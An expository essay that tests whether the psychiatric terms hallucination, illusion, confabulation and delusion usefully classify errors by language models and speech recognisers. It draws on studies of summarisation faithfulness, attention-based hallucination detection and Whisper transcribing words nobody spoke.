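# Do hallucination, illusion, confabulation and delusion usefully classify language model errors?

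## The four clinical terms and what a useful classification must do

A large language model is a computer program that writes text, such as answers to questions, summaries and code. Some of what it writes is false but reads as smoothly as the true parts. Engineers mostly call such output hallucination. Some researchers and clinicians prefer confabulation, and a few have used illusion or delusion for particular kinds of error. All four terms come from psychiatry and the study of perception, where they name different problems in people. Using separate terms for language model errors would help people fix them if the errors had different causes, but using four names for the same failure would mostly make the literature harder to read.

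"Hallucination" already has two meanings. In clinical use, it is a perception with no corresponding external stimulus. In machine learning, it is fluent output that is false or that its source does not support, and researchers differ over which they mean.

### What the words mean for patients

Physicians used to speak of "visions", a word that suited things seen but fit voices and smells badly. In the early nineteenth century, the French psychiatrist Esquirol proposed "hallucination" as one word for all the senses. According to Telles-Correia, Moreira and Gonçalves in *Hallucinations and related concepts* (2015), he used it for cases where a person is thoroughly convinced of perceiving something although no external object has acted on the senses. In an illusion, there is an object but the person misperceives it. Esquirol thought that in a clinical hallucination "everything happens in the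 brain", which gives body to images from memory, while in an illusion the nerve endings are at fault. So the distinction began as a claim about causes, but later definitions of illusion keep the real object and leave out the nerve endings.

Someone who sees a person sitting in an empty chair has a clinical hallucination, while someone who mistakes the chair itself for a crouching person has an illusion. *Visual Hallucinations in Serotonergic Psychedelics and Lewy Body Diseases* takes this example from the researcher Blom. The American Psychiatric Association makes the same distinction in its diagnostic manual, the DSM. For a hallucination, the fifth edition, quoted in *To be or not to be hallucinating*, requires an experience "with the clarity and impact of a true perception" and no external stimulation of the sense organ. It also excludes what people see or hear while dreaming, falling asleep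 or waking up.

Confabulation involves memory. A confabulating patient makes a false statement, usually about the past, with no intent to deceive. In *Hallucination, bullshit, confabulation*, the philosophy blogger hilariusbookbinder retells the neurologist Oliver Sacks's case of William Thompson, a former grocer with Korsakov's syndrome, a permanent loss of memory caused by a lack of thiamine. Within moments Thompson took Sacks in turn for a deli customer, an old friend, the kosher butcher next door, a car mechanic and a doctor he was meeting for the first time. Sacks wrote that as far as Thompson was concerned, nothing was the matter.

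Delusion is a failure of belief. In a footnote to *The Principles of Psychology*, William James called it a false opinion about a matter of fact, which often involves false perceptions but need not. *I was trying to save the world*, a paper on delusion-like ideas among meditators, gives the current DSM wording as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". The emphasis has moved from the content of the belief to how the person responds to contrary evidence. *Delusional disorder and its differentiation from schizophrenia* (Rossi Grauenfels, Henriksen and Nordgaard, 2026) retells a case from the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers. A jealous husband remembered that someone had once called his wife a floral arrangement, in German *Blumenarrangement*, and now "knew" that the remark had been about her affair with a Mr Blum.

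### Where psychiatrists disagree

These definitions look tidy next to one another. They are a good deal less tidy in use.

Clinical sources disagree on whether a person must believe a hallucination is real. Hopkins Guides' *Hallucinations*, a reference page for clinicians, requires that conviction for a true clinical hallucination. Under the World Health Organization's ICD-11, as quoted in *Perceptual Disturbances and Disorders in the ICD-11*, the person may or may not have insight. Psychiatrists have tried to put the doubtful cases under a separate heading, pseudohallucination, but Telles-Correia and colleagues show that they never agreed on what the term covers. Jaspers reserved it for experiences that lack the solidity of perception and seem to take place inside the mind. Eugen Bleuler used it for experiences that have full sensory clarity and seem to be in the outside world, but that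 the person recognises as false.

In 1799 a man named Nicolai published an account of apparitions he had seen during an illness, though he had known they were not real. They count as hallucinations under ICD-11 but not under Esquirol's definition, which requires conviction. Bleuler's definition makes them pseudohallucinations, a term the DSM's fifth edition has dropped. Jaspers's classification depends on where the figures seemed to stand.

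Hallucination is also hard to separate from illusion. The philosopher Nevia Dolcini, in *Hallucinations at the interface of philosophy and the empirical sciences* (2025), points out that patients who sometimes see things that are not there may at other times see real things incorrectly. A face seen in a curtain or a cloud comes from misperceiving a real object, yet it can feel much like a clinical hallucination, and features of a real scene can trigger a clinical hallucination. Dolcini also argues that clinical hallucinations in people with failing sight, Parkinson's disease and schizophrenia differ so much in mechanism and in how they feel that the word covers a family of phenomena rather than a single kind.

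Nearly every part of the definition of delusion has been questioned, including the requirement that the belief be false. *When Delusion Becomes Reality* describes a patient who was certain for six years that their spouse was unfaithful, because of household expenses and small changes of routine. Parts of the belief later turned out to be true, but the clinicians still found signs of delusion in how the patient had arrived at it. Jaspers had already allowed that a jealous delusion may happen to be correct. Another disputed requirement is that the belief defy the evidence. *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance* notes that everyone forms beliefs at odds with the evidence. Many delusions also follow a very strange experience, which, according to *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions*, might count as a kind of evidence.

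Confabulation and delusion also overlap. Many confabulating patients hold to their stories when someone contradicts them, as one expects with a delusion. Rossi Grauenfels and colleagues found that the psychiatrists who first described delusional disorder listed false memories and illusions among its main symptoms. One of Jaspers's patients, asked to write down his curriculum vitae, was sure that the doctor had said "periculum vitae", a danger to life, and kept insisting on it. This was an illusion because the doctor's words were real. It also confirmed what the patient already believed, so the delusion had helped to produce it.

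Much of this confusion seems to arise because the four terms have different criteria. Hallucination and illusion depend on whether there was a stimulus, confabulation on whether the person is reporting a memory, and delusion on whether they would give up the claim if shown it was wrong. One statement can therefore fit two or three of the terms at once. Sorting each model error into exactly one of the four would require mutually exclusive categories, which psychiatry does not supply.

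### How a language model produces an answer

Only a little machinery is necessary to follow the attempts at sorting.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. During training, developers adjust the model's billions of parameters until these predictions fit a vast body of existing writing. Further training on rated answers and on tasks with checkable results turns the predictor into an assistant. The method works as well as it does because true sentences are often likely ones, but the basic loop has no separate step that compares a sentence with the world.

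A model can draw an answer from its stored knowledge, which is the information held in its parameters, or from text in the prompt. Someone who asks only for the capital of Australia depends on stored knowledge, while someone who pastes in a hospital letter and asks for a summary has supplied everything the summary needs. With retrieval, a search program finds relevant documents and puts them into the prompt before the model answers, so a question that would have depended on stored knowledge can be answered from text in the prompt. The model can still misreport a document it has been given, and the document can itself be wrong. An answer can therefore be false even though it agrees with its source, or true even though it doesn't.

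Chance enters when the program picks a token. The model gives each candidate token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the usual formula turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature, a setting that the user or developer chooses. Suppose that at *T* = 1 the next word after "The capital of Australia is" has a probability of 0.6 of being Canberra, 0.3 of being Sydney and 0.1 of being Melbourne. At *T* = 0.5 these probabilities become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At *T* = 2 they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As *T* approaches zero, the program always writes Canberra. At *T* = 1 the same model, given the same question, names Sydney about three times in ten, so the error appears in some runs and not in others. If Sydney had the probability of 0.6 instead, a low temperature would produce the wrong answer every time.

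The probabilities also serve as a measure of confidence. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.73. This is an imperfect measure of confidence in a fact, because it applies to one particular wording and a model may divide its probability among several. A high probability also does not guarantee that an answer is true. If a model's probabilities are well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives at 0.7 are right, but researchers have to measure whether that holds for a given model. Expressed uncertainty, meaning statements in a reply that the model is unsure or does not know, can differ from these probabilities, since a model can write "certainly" before a token to which it assigned a probability of 0.3.

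For a program that receives only text, the nearest thing to a stimulus is the prompt. An unsupported sentence in a summary then resembles a clinical hallucination, a garbled one resembles an illusion, and a false answer from stored knowledge resembles confabulation. Many people reject the comparison outright because they think a program perceives and believes nothing. But how well a label sorts errors may not depend on how good the analogy behind it is, so the labels should be judged by some standard other than resemblance.

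### What makes a diagnosis a good one

Psychiatrists have argued over such a standard for half a century, because they too must classify most disorders by outward signs without knowing the causes. In *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness* (1970), Robins and Guze proposed five ways to validate a diagnosis: clinical description, laboratory studies, criteria that exclude other disorders, follow-up of patients over time, and studies of their families. When they applied the method to schizophrenia, follow-up and family studies separated the patients with a poor outlook from those with a good one. Robins and Guze concluded that good-prognosis "schizophrenia" was a different illness, not a mild form of the same one.

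According to *Diagnosis and Classification* (2021), a diagnosis must give the clinician information that they did not have before. If "schizophrenia" meant only the symptoms that a doctor had already written down, it would just be a shorter way to list them.

Kendell and Jablensky, in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (2003), found a gap in the reasoning of Robins and Guze, who had assumed that disorders are separate things and that the only task was to find the boundaries between them. If a disorder runs in families, Robins and Guze took that as strong evidence of a valid entity, but a trait that varies smoothly can run in families too. When their criteria failed to predict every outcome, they concluded that the criteria needed refining, though there may have been no boundary to find.

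So Kendell and Jablensky set a stricter condition. A category defined by symptoms is valid only if a "zone of rarity" separates it from its neighbours, meaning that in-between cases exist but are uncommon. A category defined by something deeper, such as a gene or a chromosome, must differ clearly from its neighbours at that level. Down's syndrome qualifies because of the extra chromosome 21. The deeper level matters because different diseases can share symptoms. Many infectious fevers cause the same sweating, headache and rash, and physicians tell them apart by the organism. Dropsy was once an accepted diagnosis, but physicians abandoned it after discovering what caused it. By this measure, most psychiatric diagnoses, including schizophrenia, have not been shown to be valid.

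Many of them are still very useful. For Kendell and Jablensky, a diagnosis has utility if it gives nontrivial information about the likely course or the response to treatment, or if it leads to testable propositions. Validity is all-or-nothing, while utility comes in degrees and depends on who is using the category. Schizophrenia may be an invaluable concept to a psychiatrist on a ward and of little use to a criminal lawyer or a geneticist. Other writers define the terms differently. Robert Spitzer, the main architect of the DSM's third edition, called a diagnosis valid if its defining features bring "useful information not contained in the definition", which is close to what Kendell and Jablensky mean by utility.

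Two of their warnings apply almost unchanged to machines. The first is that when several rival definitions of a condition pick out overlapping groups of patients, we should suspect that the condition has no natural boundary. Hallucination has many rival definitions in machine learning. The second is that once a diagnosis is in general use, people reify it, treating it as a thing that explains the symptoms. For example, people say that a model cited a nonexistent court case because it hallucinated, when their only evidence that it hallucinated is that the case does not exist.

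### Four tests for a label

This argument can be adapted into four tests for model errors, leaving out family studies, which can't be done on a language model. But an engineer can run the same model a thousand times on one question, or change a single component and run it again, which a psychiatrist can't do with a patient.

A classification is reliable if different people, given the same definitions and the same outputs, assign the same labels. Before the 1970s, psychiatrists in different countries used "schizophrenia" in different ways, and explicit criteria greatly improved agreement. When most outputs are fine, raw agreement makes a label look more reliable than it is, so researchers often correct for chance with Cohen's kappa, κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two readers each mark a tenth of the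 sentences as confabulated and agree on 90% of all sentences. They would agree on 82% by chance, so κ is only about 0.44.

A label passes the cause test if the errors under it share a mechanism that other errors lack. This is stricter than what Kendell and Jablensky require, since they point out that doctors can find a clear boundary long before they know what produces it. The stricter test is fair for language models because researchers can intervene on them directly.

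The prediction test comes from Spitzer and the follow-up studies. Knowing that an error is a "delusion" should tell us something beyond the definition. If we define a delusion as an error the model repeats after correction, we would learn something new by finding that such errors also cluster in certain subjects or come with unusually high token probabilities.

A label passes the remedy test if errors under it need a treatment that errors under other labels do not. The psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler added response to treatment to Robins and Guze's list. Aspirin relieves headaches that were not caused by a lack of aspirin, so a successful treatment is weak evidence about the cause. One treatment can also work across several labels. Telles-Correia and colleagues note that antipsychotic drugs relieve both delusions and clinical hallucinations. If retrieval reduced every kind of false answer equally,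 its success would be no reason to distinguish between them.

The best evidence for separate causes is a double dissociation, an idea from the study of brain injury. For example, one patient can no longer speak but still understands speech, while another can speak but no longer understands it. Each ability can fail while the other is spared, so the two must depend on something different. In an invented parallel, a language model gets dates wrong when it summarises documents and also makes up book titles when asked about obscure authors.

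| Invented example | Wrong dates per 100 summaries | Made-up titles per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20 | 30 |
| Document moved to the end of the prompt | 5 | 30 |
| Model trained to admit ignorance | 20 | 8 |

Together, the two changes show that the wrong dates and the made-up titles differ in more than how easy they are to fix. Moving the document cut the wrong dates but not the titles. Alone, that could mean that both errors come from one weakness and that dates are easier to fix. But the other change cut the titles and not the dates, so a difference in difficulty can't explain both results. The results don't show whether made-up titles are one kind of error or several, and they give no reason to call one of the two errors confabulation and the other illusion.

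A label can be useful even if it fails the cause test. Many different mechanisms inside a model could produce a sentence that is "not supported by the source", but an editor who sees that label on a sentence in a medical summary still knows to check the patient's notes before anyone acts on it.

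## Summaries that depart from their source: intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Computer scientists first used "hallucination" for something they wanted programs to do. A program that enlarges a small, blurred picture of a face has to make up plausible detail to replace what was lost. Eric Mjolsness introduced the word in a doctoral thesis in 1986, and Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade published a "face hallucination" algorithm in 1999. In a medical scan, made-up detail is dangerous. Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, use the word for realistic but false abnormalities that an AI system adds to a scan. They prefer "illusion" when the system misrepresents something that is there, such as by replacing a real lesion with healthy-looking tissue, and "delusion" for dreamlike errors such as an extra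 organ. Their use of "illusion" is close to the clinical one, but their "delusion" doesn't involve holding on to a belief, as a clinical delusion does.

Machine translation researchers were using "hallucination" for a failure by the 2000s. In 2017 a Google team applied it to translations that had nothing to do with the original sentence, and people working on automatic summaries later took it up, though not all of them settled on it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) lists faithfulness, factual errors and factual consistency among the other terms in use. Errors are easier to define in translations and summaries than in a chatbot's answers to open questions, because there is a source text to compare the output with.

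### One-sentence summaries of BBC news

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, divided hallucinations in summaries into intrinsic ones, which misuse material from the source, and extrinsic ones, which add material that the source does not contain. This division closely resembles the clinical distinction between illusion and hallucination, so the two kinds are natural candidates for errors with different causes.

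The study used 500 BBC articles from XSum, a collection that pairs each article with the one-sentence introduction its journalist wrote. Four summarising programs, all long obsolete, each wrote a one-sentence summary of every article, and the journalist's sentence served as a fifth summary. Three trained annotators compared each of the 2,500 summaries with its article, marked the words that the article did not support, and labelled each marked stretch as intrinsic or extrinsic. They did not mark paraphrases or anything a reader could infer from the article. The table gives the percentage of summaries in which all three annotators marked at least one word.

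| Writer of the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that can copy words from the article | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 |
| Convolutional network | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 |
| Transformer trained only on XSum | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 |
| Transformer first trained on other text | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 |
| BBC journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 |

By this measure the journalists did no better than the machines, because they knew things about the story that the article left out and put them in the introduction. Training on about 204,000 pairs of articles and introductions pushed the programs to add details that the article lacked, without giving them a journalist's means of getting those details right. That probably explains many of the extrinsic hallucinations, but the explanation is partly specific to XSum. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* describes an analysis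 of three summarising systems in which only 25% of summaries had hallucinated content.

Maynez and colleagues also suspected that intrinsic hallucinations come from a program's poor representation of the document, and extrinsic ones from a text generator that writes as if it had no document. The copying program fits this guess, since it had the lowest extrinsic rate and the highest intrinsic one. However, the four programs' intrinsic rates were close together, and the only significant differences the study reports in these rates are between the programs and the journalists. The journalists misused the article much less often than any program, but two of the programs added outside material significantly less often than the journalists did. So a writer can do a lot of one and little of the other. This is weak evidence about what goes wrong in a program, though, because the journalists' additions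 were presumably deliberate and true.

The annotators' agreement on individual words, measured by a version of kappa for more than two people, was between 0.67 and 0.73, which is usually considered substantial. But they were choosing between three labels, faithful, intrinsic and extrinsic, and most of the agreement could be about whether a word was supported at all. Suppose half the words are unsupported and everyone agrees on which half, but the annotators then label those words at random, choosing "extrinsic" three times as often as "intrinsic". Kappa would still be about 0.68. So these figures are good evidence that people can recognise unsupported words, but weak evidence that they can tell intrinsic from extrinsic ones.

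### Labelling three summaries of one story

An invented news item shows how the labels work: "A ferry ran aground outside Lisbon on Monday night. Rescuers took forty passengers ashore, while the captain and an engineer stayed on board." Suppose also that weather records show that the night was clear.

| Summary | Label | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Forty passengers stayed on board a ferry that ran aground outside Lisbon. | Intrinsic | No |
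| A ferry ran aground in thick fog outside Lisbon. | Extrinsic | No |
| A ferry ran aground outside Portugal's capital. | Extrinsic | Yes |

The first summary attaches the passengers to the wrong verb, and the second adds fog. The third adds a fact about Lisbon that the item leaves out, but hardly any reader would complain about it. An annotator might call it an inference and leave it unmarked, depending on how much common knowledge a reader is allowed to use.

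Later papers changed the definitions slightly. In *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023), an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one cannot be verified from it. If the source mentions an earthquake in 2020, dating it to 2015 is intrinsic, while adding a flood is extrinsic. Both sets of definitions classify the three ferry summaries the same way.

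The two definitions don't always give the same label. One of the BBC articles was about Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative running for mayor of London. The copying program called him "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith", presumably because UKIP's leader at the time was Nigel Farage. Maynez and colleagues label "Nigel" extrinsic because the name isn't in the article. Under the later definition it is intrinsic, because the article gives his name as Zac. Another program wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Maynez and colleagues label this intrinsic because it recombines words from the article. Under the later definition it is extrinsic, because the article never says whether Khan had been mayor. Two teams using different definitions could therefore give these errors opposite labels, even if the annotators within each team agreed closely.

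### Unsupported but true

To find out how often extrinsic additions such as "Portugal's capital" are true, Maynez and colleagues had annotators check the hallucinated summaries against Wikipedia and Google. The program with the broader training did best. It made extrinsic additions in 64.1% of its summaries. All three annotators judged about one in ten of those summaries true, or 6.6% of all its summaries.

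Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, got a very different result. They separately checked each of the 2,838 entities (names, places, dates and numbers) in 800 summaries that BART, a newer model, produced from XSum articles.

| Entities in BART's summaries | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
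| Unsupported but true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Unsupported and not shown to be true | 421 | 14.8% |
| Intrinsic errors | 55 | 1.9% |

Slightly more than half of the extrinsic additions were true. In one summary, BART turned the article's "Mr Juncker" into "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which is correct and helps the reader. Part of the gap between the two studies must come from how they counted. Maynez and colleagues judged whole sentences, so one wrong name made a sentence count as false, while Cao and colleagues could count a correct title as true even if the sentence had other errors. Cao and colleagues' annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.81.

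An editor therefore learns very little from the label "extrinsic" about whether an addition is true. Cao and colleagues found a better predictor. They hid an entity in the summary and had one model estimate its probability from the rest of the summary alone, and another estimate it with the article as well. If the entity is false, they reasoned, adding the article should not make it much more likely. They trained a simple classifier on the two probabilities and on whether the entity appears in the article. On this collection, it judged truth correctly for 91% of entities, against 81% for a method that only looked for the entity's words in the article. The probabilities hardly helped in deciding whether an entity was supported, since both methods were right about 93% of the time.

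*Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) reports that a large fraction of extrinsic hallucinations involve names and quantities. This is some evidence of a pattern that the definition doesn't already imply, as the prediction test requires. But the pattern would help separate the two labels only if intrinsic errors tended to involve other details, and numbers seem just as easy to misreport as to invent.

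### The reference point moves to the training data

Once people began asking chatbots questions without supplying a document, "unsupported by the source" no longer covered the errors they worried about. Survey writers responded by separating faithfulness, or agreement with the supplied source, from factuality, or agreement with the world. The false claim about fog is neither faithful nor factual. The phrase "Portugal's capital" is factual but unfaithful, at least to a strict annotator.

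Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, object to counting factual errors as hallucination. They call output hallucinated if it is inconsistent with what the model had access to, in the prompt or in its training data. They redefine intrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the input, and extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data and that the input neither supports nor refutes.

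Their examples use the Olympic Games. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023, and its output gives Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. By the end of 2024 this is false, but it matches the training data, so it is a failure of factuality and not a hallucination. If the output is Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games, that is an extrinsic hallucination. If the user supplies a document in which the 2024 Games took place on Mars and asks where they were held according to the document, the output "Paris" is an intrinsic hallucination, even though the Games were in Paris.

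Under the older definitions, the invented fog was extrinsic, because the news item doesn't mention the weather. Bang and colleagues count content that the input does not support as intrinsic, which would seem to include the fog, but the fog also meets their condition for extrinsic hallucination, that the input neither supports nor refutes it. In practice, additions like the fog have been classified as intrinsic. RAGTruth is a collection of model answers based on supplied texts, in which annotators marked both contradictions and baseless additions. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, follow *HalluLens* and classify all of these errors as intrinsic. By that standard, nearly everything that Maynez and colleagues counted would be intrinsic.

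Training data are also hard to check against because outsiders usually can't see them. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. They add questions about things that do not exist, such as a made-up Hong Kong bookshop. They also accept any support in the training data as enough, so a model that repeats a common misconception from the web is not hallucinating by their definition, which would surprise most users.

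Current surveys have not chosen between the versions. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, presents intrinsic and extrinsic as a widely accepted distinction and lists factuality and faithfulness as a second one. The survey defines extrinsic hallucination as inconsistent with "training data or reality". The Tokyo answer agrees with the training data but not with reality, so this definition does not clearly classify it. Anyone comparing rates of "extrinsic hallucination" across papers has to look up each paper's definition, and on the reliability test this is a worse problem than any disagreement among annotators.

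### Signs that a model has lost track of its source

All these schemes sort errors by what they conflict with, which may not match what causes them. The fog might come from training on journalists' introductions, from random token sampling or from a strong association between fog and shipwrecks. Still, errors made with a document in the prompt might have something in common inside the model, and researchers have looked for it in the attention weights.

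Most current language models contain hundreds or thousands of attention heads. Whenever the model is about to produce a token, each head spreads a set of weights over the earlier tokens, which determine how much each one contributes to the head's output. Some of those tokens belong to the prompt, and others are ones the model has just written. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, took the average weight on each group and computed, for every head, a lookback ratio:

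lookback ratio = *A*(context) / (*A*(context) + *A*(new))

If the article's tokens get an average weight of 0.003 and the summary's own tokens get 0.009, the ratio is 0.25. A low ratio means the head attends mostly to what the model has already written.

Chuang and colleagues had Llama 2 7B, a small open model, summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions from supplied documents. GPT-4o marked the unsupported passages, and in a check on 70 summaries its judgments matched human ones 97% of the time. They then trained a simple classifier on the ratios alone and scored it by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen unsupported passage as more suspect than a randomly chosen supported one, where 0.5 is guessing. A classifier trained on the question answers scored 0.85 on the summaries when given the boundaries of each passage, so the signal is not specific to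 one task. The score fell to 0.66 when the classifier had to judge every run of eight tokens, as it would in real use.

They also tried using the classifier to reduce hallucination. The model wrote eight candidate continuations at a time, and the program kept the one with the best score. On 1,000 XSum articles, the number of hallucinated summaries fell from 510 to 414. A classifier that compared each candidate's text with the source, without using attention, did just as well, but it had been trained on far more examples. The experiment shows that the ratios are informative, but not that low attention to the source causes the errors, because the method only chooses between candidates and doesn't change the attention weights.

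Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, changed the model's internals. They studied Llama 2 7B on RAGTruth, using two scores. One measures how close the new token is in meaning to the parts of the document that an attention head attends to most. The other measures how far each feed-forward layer, a component researchers associate with stored knowledge, shifts the next-word prediction. The average document score was higher in sound answers than in hallucinated ones for 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads. The later feed-forward layers shifted the prediction more in hallucinated answers.

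Sun and colleagues then disrupted attention in the heads that copy information from the text, and separately amplified the suspect feed-forward layers. Both changes reduced the probability of sound answers more than the same changes to other components did. This is causal evidence that those components help keep answers faithful to the document, although it does not show that changing them produces a particular false answer.

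Their results also complicate the idea of neglect. The attention heads had usually attended to the right part of the document, and the model lost the information later in the calculation. In an analogy with perception, most of these failures would occur at some stage of processing after the eye.

### One kind of error or several

The internal evidence gives some support to a category of errors made despite a supplied text, but much less to the older division of that category into contradictions and unsupported additions. Sun and colleagues pooled the two kinds, so their results can't distinguish them. Agnimo and colleagues tested dozens of measures of uncertainty on three small models and ranked the measures by how well they detected each kind of error in RAGTruth. The two rankings were very similar for two of the models, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.93, and less so for the third, at 0.61.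 Roughly half of the answers that contradicted their source also contained baseless additions, which makes the rankings more alike. When the researchers measured how much of each answer was wrong, instead of whether it had any error, several of the correlations became negative. The two kinds of error may therefore really differ, but there isn't enough evidence to say that they do.

Detection results seem to give only partial support to the newer division between errors against the prompt and errors from stored knowledge. On Llama 2 13B, a score based on attention reached an AUROC of 0.69 for errors against a supplied text but only 0.57 for wrong short answers from stored knowledge. Semantic density, which uses the similarity in meaning between repeated answers, scored 0.49 and 0.75 on the same tasks. But the attention score did best, at 0.87, on questions about things that don't exist, which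 came with no document to neglect. On the supplied texts, a plain count of tokens did better than the attention score. The best warning sign seems to differ from task to task, including among "extrinsic" tasks. Even a clean split between the two kinds of error would be hard to interpret, because a test of recall without a document gives the model no chance to neglect one.

The remedies differ more clearly. Retrieval can help with a wrong answer from stored knowledge, but not with a bad summary, because the right document is already in the prompt. When Sun and colleagues strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward layers, Llama models became more truthful. However, this remedy does not suit every error. *Resonant Context Anchoring* (2026) addresses "contextual disregard", in which stored knowledge overrides the facts supplied, while *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared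 Interventions* (2026) addresses the opposite problem, in which irrelevant text in the prompt distorts the answer. More attention to the prompt should help with the first problem but could easily make the second worse.

The older labels are useful to human editors regardless of this. If a summary wrongly says that the passengers stayed on board, the editor can copy the correct version from the source. But if it mentions fog and the source doesn't cover the weather, the editor must either cut the fog or find out what the weather was like.

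## Speech recognisers that transcribe words nobody spoke

A speech recogniser is a program that turns a recording into text. Sometimes it transcribes a stretch of silence as a sentence. This is probably the closest a machine error comes to a clinical hallucination, because the output reports something absent from the input. The error is also easier to check than one in a summary. If a recording contains only rain, any word in the transcript is a mistake.

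Most of the research is on Whisper, which OpenAI released in September 2022. Newer programs are more accurate in some languages, but Whisper handles 99 languages, and people still download its large-v3 version about 4.6 million times a month, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026).

### How a decoder fills a silence

Whisper works on 30 seconds of sound at a time and pads anything shorter. It first converts the sound into a spectrogram, a grid of numbers that gives the energy at each pitch and moment. An encoder turns this grid into vectors, and a decoder uses them to write the transcript, one token at a time. The decoder is a language model with one addition, which is that each prediction depends on the sound as well as on the words so far:

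*P*(next token | earlier tokens, encoded sound)

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of recordings with transcripts. The decoder learned from them how sounds match words and which words tend to follow others. Those word patterns help when a passing lorry drowns out a syllable. When nobody is speaking, the audio gives no reason to prefer one word to another, but the decoder can still use the patterns to produce a fluent sentence. To leave the transcript blank, it would have to end the text before the first word, and Zolkepli argues that it is worst at stopping.

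### Inventions in interviews and in noise

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings from interviews with 437 people through Whisper in April and May 2023. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers compared the two runs because invented text tended to change between them. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". In April Whisper added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and in May it added one about dipping sticks in egg wash.

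The researchers found invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, since the method misses any invented text that was the same in both transcripts of a recording. Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something the researchers judged harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19%, made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13%, and false authority, such as a web address or thanks to viewers, in 8%. After one speaker's sentence about rescuing a father and a cat, Whisper added a "blood-soaked stroller".

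Silence seemed to contribute to the invented text. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the recordings from people with aphasia, who pause more, and in 1.2% of the others. On average, 41% of the length of the aphasia recordings contained no voice, against 15% for the other speakers. Within each group, though, the recordings with invented text had only slightly more silence than the rest: 42.4% against 40.6% for speakers with aphasia, and 16.2% against 15.4% for the others. The share of silence is therefore a poor predictor of which recordings will contain invented text.

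By December 2023, Whisper's transcripts of only 12 of the 187 recordings still contained invented text, probably because OpenAI had updated the model. Services from five other companies invented nothing on the same recordings, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But the comparison favoured the rivals, because the researchers had chosen recordings on which Whisper had already failed.

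Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 clips of animals, machines, weather, artificial noise and silence. None contained speech, but Whisper wrote words for 40.3% of them. The temperature was set to zero, so random token sampling did not cause the errors. About a quarter of the invented transcripts were "thank you" and another tenth were "thanks for watching". Whisper also wrote "subtitles by the amara org community", a credit line from a site where volunteers subtitle videos.

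Barański and colleagues attribute such phrases largely to video transcripts in the training data. Nobody reads subtitle credits aloud, so training examples that included them presumably taught the model to write words that were not in the audio. The BBC introductions in XSum had a similar effect on summarising programs.

The length of the sound mattered more than its kind. When Barański and colleagues cut or joined 200 files to fixed lengths, Whisper wrote words for 52% of them at one second, 12% at ten seconds and 62% at thirty. The same sound often produced different words at different lengths.

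Rates from different studies are hard to compare, partly because researchers count different outputs as errors. Zolkepli found that large-v3 produced words for 61.9% of 42 silent clips, but if a lone full stop counts as an error, the error rate rises to 100%.

### Retraining a few attention heads

Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, looked for the fault in the decoder of large-v3, where each layer has 20 self-attention heads. They switched off one head number at a time and measured how often the model wrote anything when given 8,732 clips of city noise. Three of the 20 head numbers had the largest effect. They then retrained only those heads, on 105 hours of noise and music paired with empty transcripts. They measured ordinary accuracy by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

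| Version of Whisper large-v3 | Noise clips with any output | Word error rate on clear speech |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.97% | 2.12% |
| Three heads switched off | 24.10% | 3.57% |
| Three heads retrained | 15.51% | 2.19% |
| Whole decoder retrained | 0.01% | 100% |

Retraining the three heads removed most of the invented text and barely reduced accuracy on clear speech. The word error rate on a harder set of recordings rose only from 4.07% to 4.13%. Retraining the whole decoder on the same kind of data stopped the invented text but left the decoder unable to transcribe speech.

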